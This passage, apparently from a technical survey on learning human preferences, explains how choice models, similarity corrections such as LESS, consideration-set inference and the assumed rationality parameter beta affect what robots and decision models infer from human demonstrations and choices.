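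The economists' derivation of the formula attributes the randomness to hidden parts of the options' rewards and assumes that these parts are independent. This causes the problem, because three buses then get three independent chances to beat the train. If the hidden part is really a fondness for buses, all three share it, so together they have only one chance.

### The economists' repairs

In a nested logit model, the analyst sorts the options into groups beforehand and lets the hidden parts of their utilities be correlated within each group. The person in effect picks a group and then an option from it. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different process, elimination by aspects, in which the person picks a property, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains.

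Gul and colleagues propose the attribute rule, in which the person picks an attribute and then an option that has it:

$$P(c \mid C) = \sum_{x} \frac{w_x}{\sum_{x'} w_{x'}} \cdot \frac{\eta_x(c)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \eta_x(c')}$$

Here x runs over the attributes that at least one option in C has, w_x is the value of attribute x, and η_x(c) is how strongly option c has it, usually 0 or 1. In the bus example, let the attribute "bus" have a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2. The person picks "bus" 3/5 of the time, however many buses there are, and then divides that share among the buses. If no two options share an attribute, the rule reduces to Luce's.

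Attributes can also overlap. Suppose a large airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them. Each destination accounts for half the choice probability, split equally among the airlines that fly there. Against one small airline, the large one gets all of one half and shares the other, so its probability is 3/4. With all three on offer, it shares both halves and gets 1/2. Luce's rule, fitted to the pairs, would predict 3/5. Elimination by aspects can't approximate this pattern either. *The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023) offers a simpler repair specifically for duplicates.

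Under the Boltzmann rule and all of these repairs, adding an option never makes another option more likely to be chosen. In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, Caliari and Petri (2025) model people for whom adding an option can have this effect. Their decision-maker keeps only the options that are good enough, by a standard that may depend on the menu, and applies Luce's rule to those. Suppose three options with weights 3, 2 and 2 all pass, so the person picks the best one 43% of the time. If a new option of weight 3 raises the standard enough to exclude the two weaker ones, the person picks the original best option 50% of the time. Long menus can also harm such a person, which in the model happens exactly when they keep an option from a long menu that they would have rejected from a shorter one.

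### Counting similar trajectories together

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapt the attribute rule to robot trajectories. They start by treating a trajectory's whole list of features as its only attribute, so that trajectories with identical features count as one option and share its probability. Trajectories in a continuous space rarely match exactly, so the researchers replace the test for identical features with a similarity score s that falls smoothly as the features move apart. They call the resulting model LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections":

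$$P(\xi \mid r) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

The sum in the denominator measures how crowded the trajectory's neighbourhood is. In the example with four routes, let each right-hand route have similarity 1 to itself, s to each of the other two and 0 to the left route. Each right-hand route then has a density of 1 + 2s, and the left route's probability is (1 + 2s)/(4 + 2s). This is 25% if the copies count as unrelated (s = 0), 40% if they are half similar (s = 0.5) and 50% if they are identical (s = 1).

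The score is a bell curve whose width, σ, sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. The program picks the σ that best fits the spread of a sample of trajectories. The formula as printed includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which would push σ to zero and turn LESS back into the Boltzmann rule. The usual remedy is to leave that term out.

To test whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group saw a left and a right route of equal length, plus a bad route through the obstacle as the attention check. The other group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first. In the control group, 47.5% chose the left route. Given that figure, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of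 the other group would choose it, while LESS predicts 47.5% again because it counts the three right-hand routes as one. In the experiment, 41% of that group chose the left route.

A chi-square test rejected the Boltzmann prediction and did not reject the one from LESS. But the test treats 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 19 of 40 people. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction from about 0.01 to about 0.08. The study therefore favours LESS but is not conclusive. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted.

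### Learning too little and too much

Duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a demonstration moves the learner's weights in the direction

$$\phi(\xi_{\text{demo}}) - \sum_{\xi'} P(\xi' \mid r)\, \phi(\xi')$$

which is the demonstration's features minus the average features the learner expected. If most of the choice set resembles the demonstration, the two nearly cancel and the learner hardly changes its mind. If the demonstration lies in a sparse region, far from the bulk of the options, the difference is large and the learner changes its mind a great deal.

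In the earlier two-option example, adding three copies of the chosen option lowered the probability of the correct reward function from 73% to 61%. Adding three copies of the rejected option instead would have raised it to 83%. The person expressed the same preference in all three cases, and LESS gives 73% in each because it divides the weight of four identical options by four.

In a simulated grid with two objects, Bobu and colleagues generated demonstrations from people who followed either LESS or the Boltzmann rule. Each model recovered the true reward function better when the simulated people followed it, so the benefit of LESS depends on whether real people choose as it assumes. In one set of demonstrations, most trajectories kept far from both objects and lay in a sparse region, while two passed near the lower object and lay in a denser one. The Boltzmann learner gave those two almost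 no weight and assigned high probability to the person wanting to avoid both objects. LESS divided its probability between that and indifference to the lower object. The Boltzmann learner's answer happened to be correct, but if the two trajectories near the object had been in the sparse region, it would have assigned just as high a probability to the wrong answer.

### A sample is also a choice set

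If a learner estimates the denominator by adding up the terms for a sample of trajectories, its formula is exactly the Boltzmann rule for a person who had only those options. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2020)* explicitly assumes that the driver chooses from a limited number of feasible trajectories instead of the full space.

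The learner's conclusion then depends on the mix of options in the sample. Suppose a person goes left, and the learner is deciding between a reward function that gives left routes 1 and right routes 0 and another that does the reverse. At β = 1, a sample of five left routes and five right routes gives the first reward function a probability of 73%. A sample with one left route and nine right routes gives 86%, and one with nine left routes and one right route gives 56%.

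A standard correction divides each sampled term by the probability of drawing that trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this makes the estimate of the denominator right on average, provided the sampler could produce any trajectory. The correction removes the sampler's bias, but the estimate then counts all the near-copies in the full space again. There is also no neutral way to count that space, because trajectories spread evenly over the arm's joint angles are not spread evenly over the positions of its hand.

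Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, point out that a small sample can omit trajectories that are more probable than the demonstration, and that sampling only around the demonstration may miss informative alternatives. Their method computes the best trajectory under its current estimate of the reward, compares it with the demonstration, adjusts the estimate and repeats. In tests with a simulated point that had to avoid obstacles, the choice set at each step contained only the demonstration and the latest alternative. The method converged after two to six rounds and came closer to the demonstration's true cost than two methods that began with 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. But a solver had produced the demonstrations from known weights, so the demonstrator was perfect.

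Bobu and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample affects what the learner infers. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in a third. For each demonstration and each sample size (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories), the learner computed ten posteriors from ten different samples, and the researchers measured how much the posteriors disagreed. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann rule with samples of up to 100, and the two did equally well with larger ones. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task. In the body task, the two methods differed significantly only with samples of 1,000.

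When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed, and the Boltzmann rule was more consistent, at least with the smallest samples. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the influence of demonstrations in sparse regions. A few of the 12 demonstrations are likely to fall in such regions, and they dominate the Boltzmann posterior whichever sample the learner draws. If those few agree, the answer is stable.

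However, this measure tests stability rather than accuracy, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations would have scored perfectly. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the study can't show which method came closer to them with either single or pooled demonstrations.

### Duplicates in learned decision models

The same problem has turned up recently in decision models, programs that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each. Many of them compute these probabilities by applying the Boltzmann formula to learned scores instead of rewards. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial model called Jev, mainly on sorting customers' messages by what the customer wanted. In 547 cases where the right answer had a plausible rival, they added a paraphrase of the rival to the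 list. The right answer's average probability dropped only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts about 49%. But the paraphrase took only a third of the rival's share, not the half it would get if Jev treated the two as equivalent. A different model, which scores each option separately, behaved much more as Luce's axiom predicts.

In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) added five paraphrases of one wrong option, and accuracy dropped from 88% to 56% for one model and from 96% to 57% for another. The second model scores each option separately, so the extra options didn't change the right answer's score. Exact copies would have lowered the right answer's probability but kept it ranked first. The second model's accuracy must therefore have dropped because some paraphrases scored higher than the original wording, just as three buses with independent hidden rewards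 have three chances to beat the train.

Their remedy applies the LESS correction in another setting, dividing each option's weight by the number of similar options on the list. This raised the second model's accuracy from 57% to 74%. It didn't improve the first model's accuracy, because that model processes all the options together and the copies change the scores themselves. Learning a reward function from people's comparisons has a related weakness, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) also propose weights based on similarity to address it in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*.

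### Similar in what respect?

All these corrections need a measure of similarity, and that measure can be wrong. Suppose three routes differ only in the height at which they pass a laptop, and the robot has no feature for height. LESS counts them as one option, although the person may have chosen carefully among them. An irrelevant feature can have the opposite effect, making LESS treat real duplicates as separate options. If the robot measures one feature in centimetres instead of metres, a reward function can compensate with a smaller weight, but LESS uses a single σ for all features, so the change of units alters which trajectories count as similar.

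Ahmmed and Tuhin had trouble telling paraphrased options from distinct ones. In their first model's internal representations, paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.98 and distinct options 0.80, where 1 means identical, so nearly every option looked like a copy. When they subtracted the average representation of the options in each question, the similarity between paraphrases fell to 0.19, so paraphrases no longer looked like copies. Subtracting a fixed average, computed beforehand from lists without copies, separated the two groups, with paraphrases at 0.93 and distinct options at 0.46.

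Bobu and colleagues tested the objection by simulating people whose sense of similarity depended on two features unknown to the robot, a trajectory's average horizontal and vertical position. LESS still inferred rewards better than the Boltzmann rule. This is only mildly reassuring, since the simulated people otherwise followed LESS. The researchers acknowledge that if a missing feature made every option look distinct to a person, that person's behaviour would approach the Boltzmann rule, and the Boltzmann learner might do better. They suggest that a robot could compare whole trajectories instead of features, but that assumes people judge similarity by shape alone.

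People's sense of similarity also varies. In *Similarity in Context*, Urminsky reports six studies in which the basis of similarity shifted over time and with other cues. The shift changed which of two existing products lost buyers to a new product positioned between them.

Gul and colleagues argue that an option's attributes depend on who is choosing, so an analyst has to infer them from behaviour. Two buses are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of choosing the remaining options, so they may not be duplicates for a traveller who cares about colour. Under their conditions, an analyst can identify the attributes completely from choice frequencies, but only by observing choices from a very rich collection of option sets. A robot that has seen a few demonstrations, all from one choice set that it had to assume, has almost none of that data.

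## Can the options a person considered be inferred from data?

A learner could try to infer the choice set instead of assuming it. Economists have long tried to do this, and they call the options on offer the "menu" and the options a person weighs the "consideration set."

The usual starting point is a 1977 model by Charles Manski. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, each person in this model draws a choice set from a distribution that the researcher doesn't know. If A is the menu, the probability of choosing option a is

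$$P(a \mid A) = \sum_{C \subseteq A} \pi(C \mid A)\, P(a \mid C)$$

Here π(C | A) is the probability that the person considers exactly the options in C, and P(a | C) is the probability that they then pick a. The observer sees only the left-hand side. From choices, the observer can infer preferences if everyone considers the whole menu, but only what people considered if everyone considers just one option.

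### Disliked or not noticed?

Suppose a shop sells two teas, and a customer buys tea A on 80% of visits and tea B on the other 20%. At least three explanations fit:

- The customer always notices both and prefers A. With the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, A is better by 1.39 units of reward.
- The customer likes both equally but notices B on only 40% of visits, and picks at random when they notice both.
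- The customer always prefers B but notices it on only 20% of visits.

Observing more visits to the same shop would never show which of these explanations is correct, yet a robot sent to buy the tea should choose A if the first is correct and B if the third is.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay point out in *Revealed Attention* (2012) that without some restriction on attention, any preference is compatible with any behaviour, because the person may have ignored everything except what they chose. A researcher therefore has to assume something about how attention works and find data in which the menu or the options change.

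### When removing an unchosen option changes the choice

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that if a person hasn't noticed an option, removing it doesn't change what else they notice. With Γ(A) for the consideration set at menu A,

$$\Gamma(A) = \Gamma(A \setminus \{y\}) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(A)$$

For example, if someone looks only at the first page of search results, deleting a result from page five doesn't change the results they see.

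Suppose a person picks x, but picks something else when y is out of stock. If they had overlooked y, removing it would have changed neither their consideration set nor their choice. So they must have noticed y, and because they picked x anyway, they prefer x to y.

In one of the paper's examples, a supermarket sells four products in two aisles, and a customer visits only the first aisle, which holds two. Her true ranking, from best to worst, is t, x, z, y. When all four are in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and she buys z. When y sells out, the shop moves x into the first aisle, and she buys x. When z sells out too, t takes its place, and she buys t. Her switch from z to x shows that she prefers z to y, and her switch from x to t shows that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y.

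The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle, and y has priority, so she never buys x while y is in stock. A learner that assumed she considered the whole shop would wrongly conclude that she prefers y to x. The method correctly infers that she prefers x, but it can't rank t, her favourite, because when she chooses t, removing another product never changes her choice.

The method also reveals nothing about the shopper who overlooked the cheaper, fuller packet of peanuts, because it learns from switches and she buys the flashy packet whether or not the other one is on the shelf. It also requires choices without random error. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes switches by chance, and one such switch could look like evidence of a preference.

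### Attention as a probability

Random choices can be an advantage if the randomness comes from attention. In the model of Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, a person has a fixed ranking and notices each option a independently with probability γ(a). They pick the best option they notice, so they pick a only if they notice it and miss everything better:

$$P(a \mid A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a} (1 - \gamma(b))$$

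The symbol b ≻ a means that the person prefers b to a. If they notice nothing, they leave with nothing.

Suppose the peanut shopper prefers the full packet but notices it only 25% of the time, while she notices the flashy one 80% of the time. With both on the shelf, she buys the flashy packet when she notices it but misses the full one, which happens with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

| Packets on the shelf | Buys full | Buys flashy | Buys neither |
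|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Full only | 25% | – | 75% |
| Flashy only | – | 80% | 20% |

She buys the flashy packet more than twice as often as the full one, but the changes between rows show that she prefers the full one. Removing the flashy packet leaves sales of the full one at 25%, because she already bought the full one whenever she noticed it. Removing the full packet raises sales of the flashy one from 60% to 80%. The packet she prefers is the one whose sales don't depend on whether the other is available. A Boltzmann model fitted to the first row also predicts 80% for the flashy packet on its own, but it predicts 62.5% for the full packet on its own, not 25%. Removing the flashy packet is therefore enough to tell the two models apart.

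The learner can even recover attention without knowing the ranking, from how often the person buys nothing. Write P₀ for that probability, and add a third packet that the shopper notices half the time. Then

$$\gamma(\text{full}) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{P_0(\text{full, flashy})\; P_0(\text{full, third})}{P_0(\text{flashy, third})}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.375}{0.10}} = 0.25$$

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies from every possible menu uniquely determine the person's ranking of the options and the probability that they pay attention to each one. The proof relies on each option's attention probability staying the same across menus. If that probability can vary freely with the other options on the menu, every ranking fits every set of data. To support their assumption, they cite a study of product brands that found no need to model correlations between the chances of considering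 different brands.

Whether a person can choose nothing also affects what can be inferred. Manzini and Mariotti consider a version in which a person who notices no options looks again until they notice one. If such a person takes the bus and the train equally often, they may prefer the train but notice it only half the time while always noticing the bus, or the reverse. Robot demonstrations resemble this version, because a person asked for a demonstration usually has to give one.

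Their model also complicates the example of the identical buses. Suppose a traveller prefers any bus to the train, notices each bus half the time and notices the train 80% of the time. They take the train 40% of the time when there is one bus and 20% of the time when there are two, because they are less likely to miss both buses than to miss one. A correction that counts identical buses as a single option would wrongly predict no change.

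Even perfect data can't distinguish a diner who notices the fish on 30% of visits from one who always notices it but is in the mood for it on 30% of visits, because both make the same choices. Manzini and Mariotti suggest imagining that the waiter brings the fish by mistake. The diner who overlooked it is pleased, while the one who wasn't in the mood is annoyed. A robot that acts on inferred preferences is in the waiter's position and can't predict from choice data alone whether the person will be pleased or annoyed.

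### Unequal responses to price

Researchers can seldom remove products from a real market, but prices change all the time. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, use a symmetry that holds when people consider everything. In the Boltzmann model, if an option's reward falls by one unit for each unit of price p, then

$$\frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial p_b} = \beta\, P(a)\, P(b) = \frac{\partial P(b)}{\partial p_a}$$

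Raising the price of b therefore sends as many buyers to a as raising the price of a sends to b. Many other standard models of choice have the same property. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that, under their assumptions, if this symmetry fails, people sometimes don't consider every option.

Their simplest model concerns people who already have a product, such as an insurance plan, and keep it unless something prompts them to look around. Suppose 20% of customers look around and half of those choose the rival plan, so 10% switch. If the rival cuts its price by $10, the half becomes 51%, and switching rises to 10.2%. If the current plan instead raises its price by $10, the comparison between the plans changes by the same amount, but the increase also prompts more people to look, say 21%. Switching then rises to 10.7%. The researcher can work backwards from the difference. With μ for the share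 who look around, s for the observed share choosing each plan, 0 for the current plan and j for the rival,

$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

Here, dividing the extra half a percentage point by the 10% who switch implies that the price rise increased μ by about 5%. This gives only the change in attention. To find its level, the researcher needs a further assumption, such as that everyone looks around once the price is high enough, or that attention follows a particular curve.

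The method can't detect inattention that never varies. If 20% of customers look around whatever the price, both price changes raise switching to 10.2%, so their effects remain symmetric. The method also wouldn't help with a shopper whose chance of noticing the cheaper peanuts doesn't depend on their price or packaging.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model, in which people notice each product independently, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore, and more expensive goods were more likely to appear. With the actual subsets, the standard model estimated the effect of a dollar on a good's reward as −0.17. Wrongly assuming that all ten goods were always available changed the estimate to −0.05, since students often bought expensive goods simply because they were on the screen. The new method used only the purchases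 and prices, and it gave −0.20 or −0.16, depending on the estimation technique. Because the experimenters generated the subsets using the same model of attention that the method assumes, the experiment is good evidence that the method works with real preferences but provides little evidence about whether real attention follows the model.

They then studied 79,286 people in Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for the elderly. Almost 94% kept the previous year's plan. If they had considered every plan, this would imply that the effort and inconvenience of switching were equivalent to losing $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimate to $287. Only about 15% looked beyond their current plan, and on average people considered 1.97 of the roughly 12 plans available.

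The two estimates lead to opposite advice on a proposal to move people automatically to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. Under the full-attention estimate, everyone would switch back and the policy would achieve nothing, while under the limited-attention estimate, 96% would stay and the average benefit would be $46. If the policy moved only people whose savings exceeded the cost of switching, those people would gain an average of $479. These are model predictions, as nobody had tried the policy.

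### When the options depend on the person's tastes

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's models assume that the hidden influences on attention are unrelated to the hidden influences on preference. This assumption often fails, as with the shopper who ignores wines because they are expensive. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) shows that a researcher can still recover preferences if other variables meet certain conditions. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) offers a method that makes fewer assumptions about how choice sets form, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that the data then no longer determine a single answer.

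A learner that knows every choice set can still be misled if people with different tastes see different options. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) give an example in which a quarter of the people choosing a pet are cat people and the rest are dog people. Cat people choose a dog 25% of the time, dog people choose one 75% of the time, and nobody wants a fish. Three quarters of the cat people see only cats and dogs, while three quarters of the dog people see fish as well. Overall, people choose a dog 50% of the time when fish are not offered and 70% when they are, so a learner that ignores the differences in taste could wrongly infer that offering fish makes people prefer dogs.

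Of the six people who see only a cat and a dog, three are cat people and three are dog people, and 50% choose the dog. Of the ten who also see a fish, one is a cat person and nine are dog people, and 70% choose the dog. The percentage is higher in the second group because more of its members are dog people, but this can make it look as if the fish makes dogs more attractive. If everyone saw the same animals, 62.5% would choose the dog, with or without the fish. Tomlinson and colleagues call this problem choice set confounding.

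When the menus people see depend on their preferences, the combined data can provably show any pattern of choice frequencies, even if every individual follows the Boltzmann rule. For example, if each menu is shown to a different person, each person's preferences only have to match the frequencies for one menu. Without information about the people, a learner can't tell whether an option changes how people see the others or whether menus with that option are shown to different kinds of people.

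A much-used survey of how people in San Francisco travel to work probably contains the same illusion. Among people with four ways to travel, 72% drove alone, compared with 83% of those who could also cycle. Researchers had inferred each person's options from their circumstances. For instance, they counted walking as an option only if the destination was less than four miles away. A model in which options influence one another fitted the data much better than the plain Boltzmann rule. But most of that advantage disappeared when Tomlinson and colleagues included the travellers' characteristics in both models, and the rest was not statistically significant.

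They adapt several corrections from research on cause and effect. One weights each choice in inverse proportion to the probability that the person would see that choice set. In the pet example, cat people are three times as likely as dog people to see two animals, so each dog person who sees two counts three times as much. The 3 cat people and 3 dog people then count as 3 and 9, and the share choosing a dog is (0.75 + 6.75)/12, or 62.5%. This works if the learner has data on the characteristics that determined the choice sets, and if everyone had some chance of seeing each set.

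Another correction is to include people's characteristics in the reward function, which works if those characteristics fully account for differences in taste. If no characteristics are available, the learner can group people by the options they saw and fit a separate model to each group, assuming that similar people see similar options. This method described purchases in one online shop's data better than a standard model that grouped people by their choices alone.

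Tomlinson and colleagues also applied the weights to hotel bookings on Expedia, which greatly reduced the estimated deterrent effect of high prices. This is plausible, because when a website already shows people hotels they like, they choose mainly on price. But nobody knows what the same people would have booked from a random list.

### Do demonstrations supply the data?

| Method | What it needs | Do demonstrations supply it? |
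|---|---|---|
| Removing unchosen options | The same person's choices before and after, without random error | Only if someone blocks options and asks again |
| Independent noticing | Choice frequencies from many menus, including how often the person takes nothing | Rarely |
| Unequal responses | Many choices as known prices or other attributes change | Perhaps for thousands of drivers, but not for one user |
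| Weighting | Recorded choice sets and the characteristics that determined them | No, because nobody records the sets |

Surveys show more clearly than demonstrations which options a person considered, because the researcher decides what to offer, but people may still have other options in mind. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference* compares models with and without the real products that people might buy instead, and finds that leaving these out can noticeably bias estimates of how much people gain or lose. Correcting this bias requires a list of the real substitutes, but not knowledge of which one each person would choose. Similarly, a robot's designer could perhaps list other ways to do a task without knowing which of them the user had thought of.

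A robot could also create some of the missing data by closing off a route and asking for another demonstration. If closing a route the person hadn't taken leads them to change routes, they had probably been considering the closed one. This wouldn't help with the joystick user who spills 75% of the coffee, because blocking the upright position makes no difference to someone who can't reach it or someone who wants to spill. Giving the user a better joystick would be more informative. Without such data, alternatives generated from a demonstration remain guesses about the choice set.

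Perhaps the closest application in reward learning comes from Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. With C for the set of objects the driver attends to and λ for the driver's tendencies to notice or ignore each type of object, the probability of a trajectory is

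$$P(\xi \mid \lambda) = \sum_{C} P(\xi \mid C)\, P(C \mid \lambda)$$

This has the same form as Manski's mixture, but the hidden set contains objects instead of options. A driver who ignores a patch of ice may still consider the route across it but misjudge how dangerous it is. A learner that assumed the driver had seen the ice might conclude that they didn't mind skidding towards parked cars.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated each driver's attention tendencies from 125 trajectories. The estimates were more accurate for traffic cones than for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers in the model attend to one when it matters, almost regardless of their tendencies, which makes those tendencies hard to infer from behaviour. The method also assumes the reward function is known and infers only attention. Preference inference has to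 recover the reward function too, and without further assumptions, we can't separate a person's goals from their biases by observing their behaviour.

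## How rational should the machine assume the person to be?

Even with the right features and choice set, a learner must choose a value for β, which sets how often it assumes the person makes mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers usually leave β at 1 or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Whether this is harmful depends on what else the learner assumes about the reward.

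### Why a wrong β can be harmless

In the Boltzmann formula, β and the reward appear only as a product. Doubling all the reward weights and halving β therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Bobu and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper on demonstrations and corrections. With one kind of feedback and no limit on the size of the rewards, a learner can infer the product but not β or the reward separately.

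Suppose a person compares eight pairs of walking routes. The routes in each pair are identical except that one is muddy, and the person picks the dry one seven times. The data fit best when β times the penalty for mud is ln 7, or about 1.95. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of 1.95, and one that assumes β = 10 infers 0.195. A robot using either estimate takes the dry route, because multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number never changes which route is best.

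This stops being true if the learner infers only part of the reward. For example, the designer might specify a penalty of 0.5 for each minute of delay and leave the learner to infer the penalty for mud. If β is about 2, the inferred penalty is about 1, so a one-minute detour around the mud is worthwhile. If β is 10, the inferred penalty is only 0.195, so the robot walks through the mud.

### When the scale of reward is fixed

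A prior can also fix the scale. Suppose the learner considers just two reward functions, equally likely beforehand. In one, mud costs 1, and in the other it costs nothing. The same eight choices then lead to very different conclusions:

| Assumed β | Probability that the person minds mud |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 1% |

At β = 10, a person who minds mud would pick the muddy route about once in 22,000 choices, so one muddy choice outweighs seven dry ones. More data in the same proportion would not help. With 70 dry choices and 10 muddy ones, the learner that assumes β = 0.2 gives a 99.6% probability that the person minds mud, while the learner that assumes β = 10 gives an even higher probability than before that the person does not.

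Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person passes up an option that is better by L, the likelihood of their choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−βL), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They also state that if the person never makes mistakes, no reward function explains the choices better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the likelihood, and the result does not hold in general. Suppose the chosen route scores 0.1 higher than the alternative under the true reward function and 1 higher under another. The second function then makes the choice more likely at any positive, finite β. Assuming too low a β for a careful person therefore has its own drawback, because it favours reward functions that exaggerate how much better the chosen options were. These functions give the highest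 reward to the person's preferred option in the choices the learner has seen, but they may not do so in other choices.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the harm from a small mismatch. Their method limits the size of the reward weights and assumes a known β. If the expert's β differs from the assumed one, the expert behaves exactly like someone with the assumed β and a rescaled reward function. As long as the rescaled weights stay within the limit, the extra loss is at most

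$$\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}} - 1\right)^2 \times \text{a constant that depends on the task}$$

The first factor is 0.01 if the true β is 10% higher than the assumed one, and 0.04 if it is 20% higher. More demonstrations do not remove this loss. It arises because the measure of performance includes a bonus for random behaviour, so the scale of the reward affects how random the best policy is. A robot that maximised only the inferred reward would lose nothing from the rescaling. In this setting, assuming a low β is more likely to cause trouble with the limit than assuming a high one, because a low β scales the weights up.

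### Few demonstrations and cautious robots

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the effect of assuming the wrong β depends on the amount of data. Their method learns a probability distribution over the long-run value of each action and derives the rewards from it, so it doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward function. In most of their experiments, they gave the learner the demonstrator's true β. For this test, they chose four values of β that produce behaviour ranging from nearly random to nearly perfect in small grids. They tried every combination of true and assumed β with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, repeating each 30 times.

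With little data, the learner did best when it was set to assume a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it. A low β gives each demonstration less weight, which probably keeps the learner from drawing strong conclusions from a few actions. Bajgar and colleagues compared the probability the learner gave to the best action with the probability the demonstrator gave it. They did not measure how much reward a robot would lose, so the result is only indirect evidence about regret.

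β matters more if the robot plans cautiously, because it affects how uncertain the posterior is. In another of their examples, a robot that plans with the average reward takes a shortcut through a square of unknown reward, while one that first subtracts two standard deviations from that average goes around it.

Cautious planning cannot make up for a β that is far too high. In inverse reward design, a robot can draw ten reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In the mud example with β = 10, there is an 89% chance that none of the ten samples penalizes mud, in which case the robot walks through it. With β = 0.2, at least one sample almost always includes the penalty, but a learner that underestimates β this badly may also take detours around things the person doesn't mind.

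A learner's confidence need not rise steadily with the assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues describe it as rising, but their proof compares only β = 0 and infinite β. In the mud example, confidence falls between β = 2 and β = 5, as the learner goes from being fairly sure of the right answer to being sure of the wrong one.

### Measuring β for each kind of feedback

Comparing two finished trajectories is usually easier than steering a robot, so the same person may have a high β for comparisons and a low one for demonstrations. When a learner combines the two, a wrong β no longer just rescales the inferred reward, because both kinds of feedback have to fit the same reward function. If the learner assumes β = 1 for both, reliable comparisons suggest large rewards and noisy demonstrations suggest small ones, so no single scale fits both.

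Ghosal and colleagues measure β separately for each kind of feedback. In a calibration phase, they give the person a known reward function to pursue, then choose the β that makes the person's feedback most likely. They tested this on 10-by-10 grids with squares in four colours, where the reward depended on the colour. All candidate reward functions had weights of the same overall size, so β had a definite meaning. The learner saw five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then five more for an unknown one.

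For simulated Boltzmann-rational people, the calibrated learner did about as well as one that knew the true β. A learner that always assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were noisier than it assumed. When people were more reliable than it assumed, its regret was about the same as the others', but underestimating β led to larger errors in its reward weights.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret for people who neglected later rewards and for people who fixated on the most intense moment of a trajectory, but not for people who were too optimistic about what would happen. Regret was measured on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. For people with both of the first two biases, it was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so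 the improvement from fitting is likely but not certain. Fitting a single number can apparently correct for some of the effect of a bias, but it can't represent the bias's pattern.

### Choosing what to ask

The assumed β also affects which feedback a learner requests. Ghosal and colleagues find that the best choice depends on how reliable the person is, whereas earlier simulations suggested asking for demonstrations first and comparisons later. When they gave simulated people the same β for every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A careless demonstrator may produce any of many trajectories, most of which reveal little. In a comparison, the learner can choose the two trajectories so that either answer is informative.

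In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct values to select questions mattered more than using them to interpret the answers, because the default made comparisons look less useful than they were. In another test, the default of 10 was too high for every type of feedback, and demonstrations were the most reliable. The learner mostly selected demonstrations anyway, so the main problem was that it gave the answers too much weight.

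Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when there is no good estimate of β. Their first test shows an exception, since a learner that underestimates how rational people's comparisons are may not request them.

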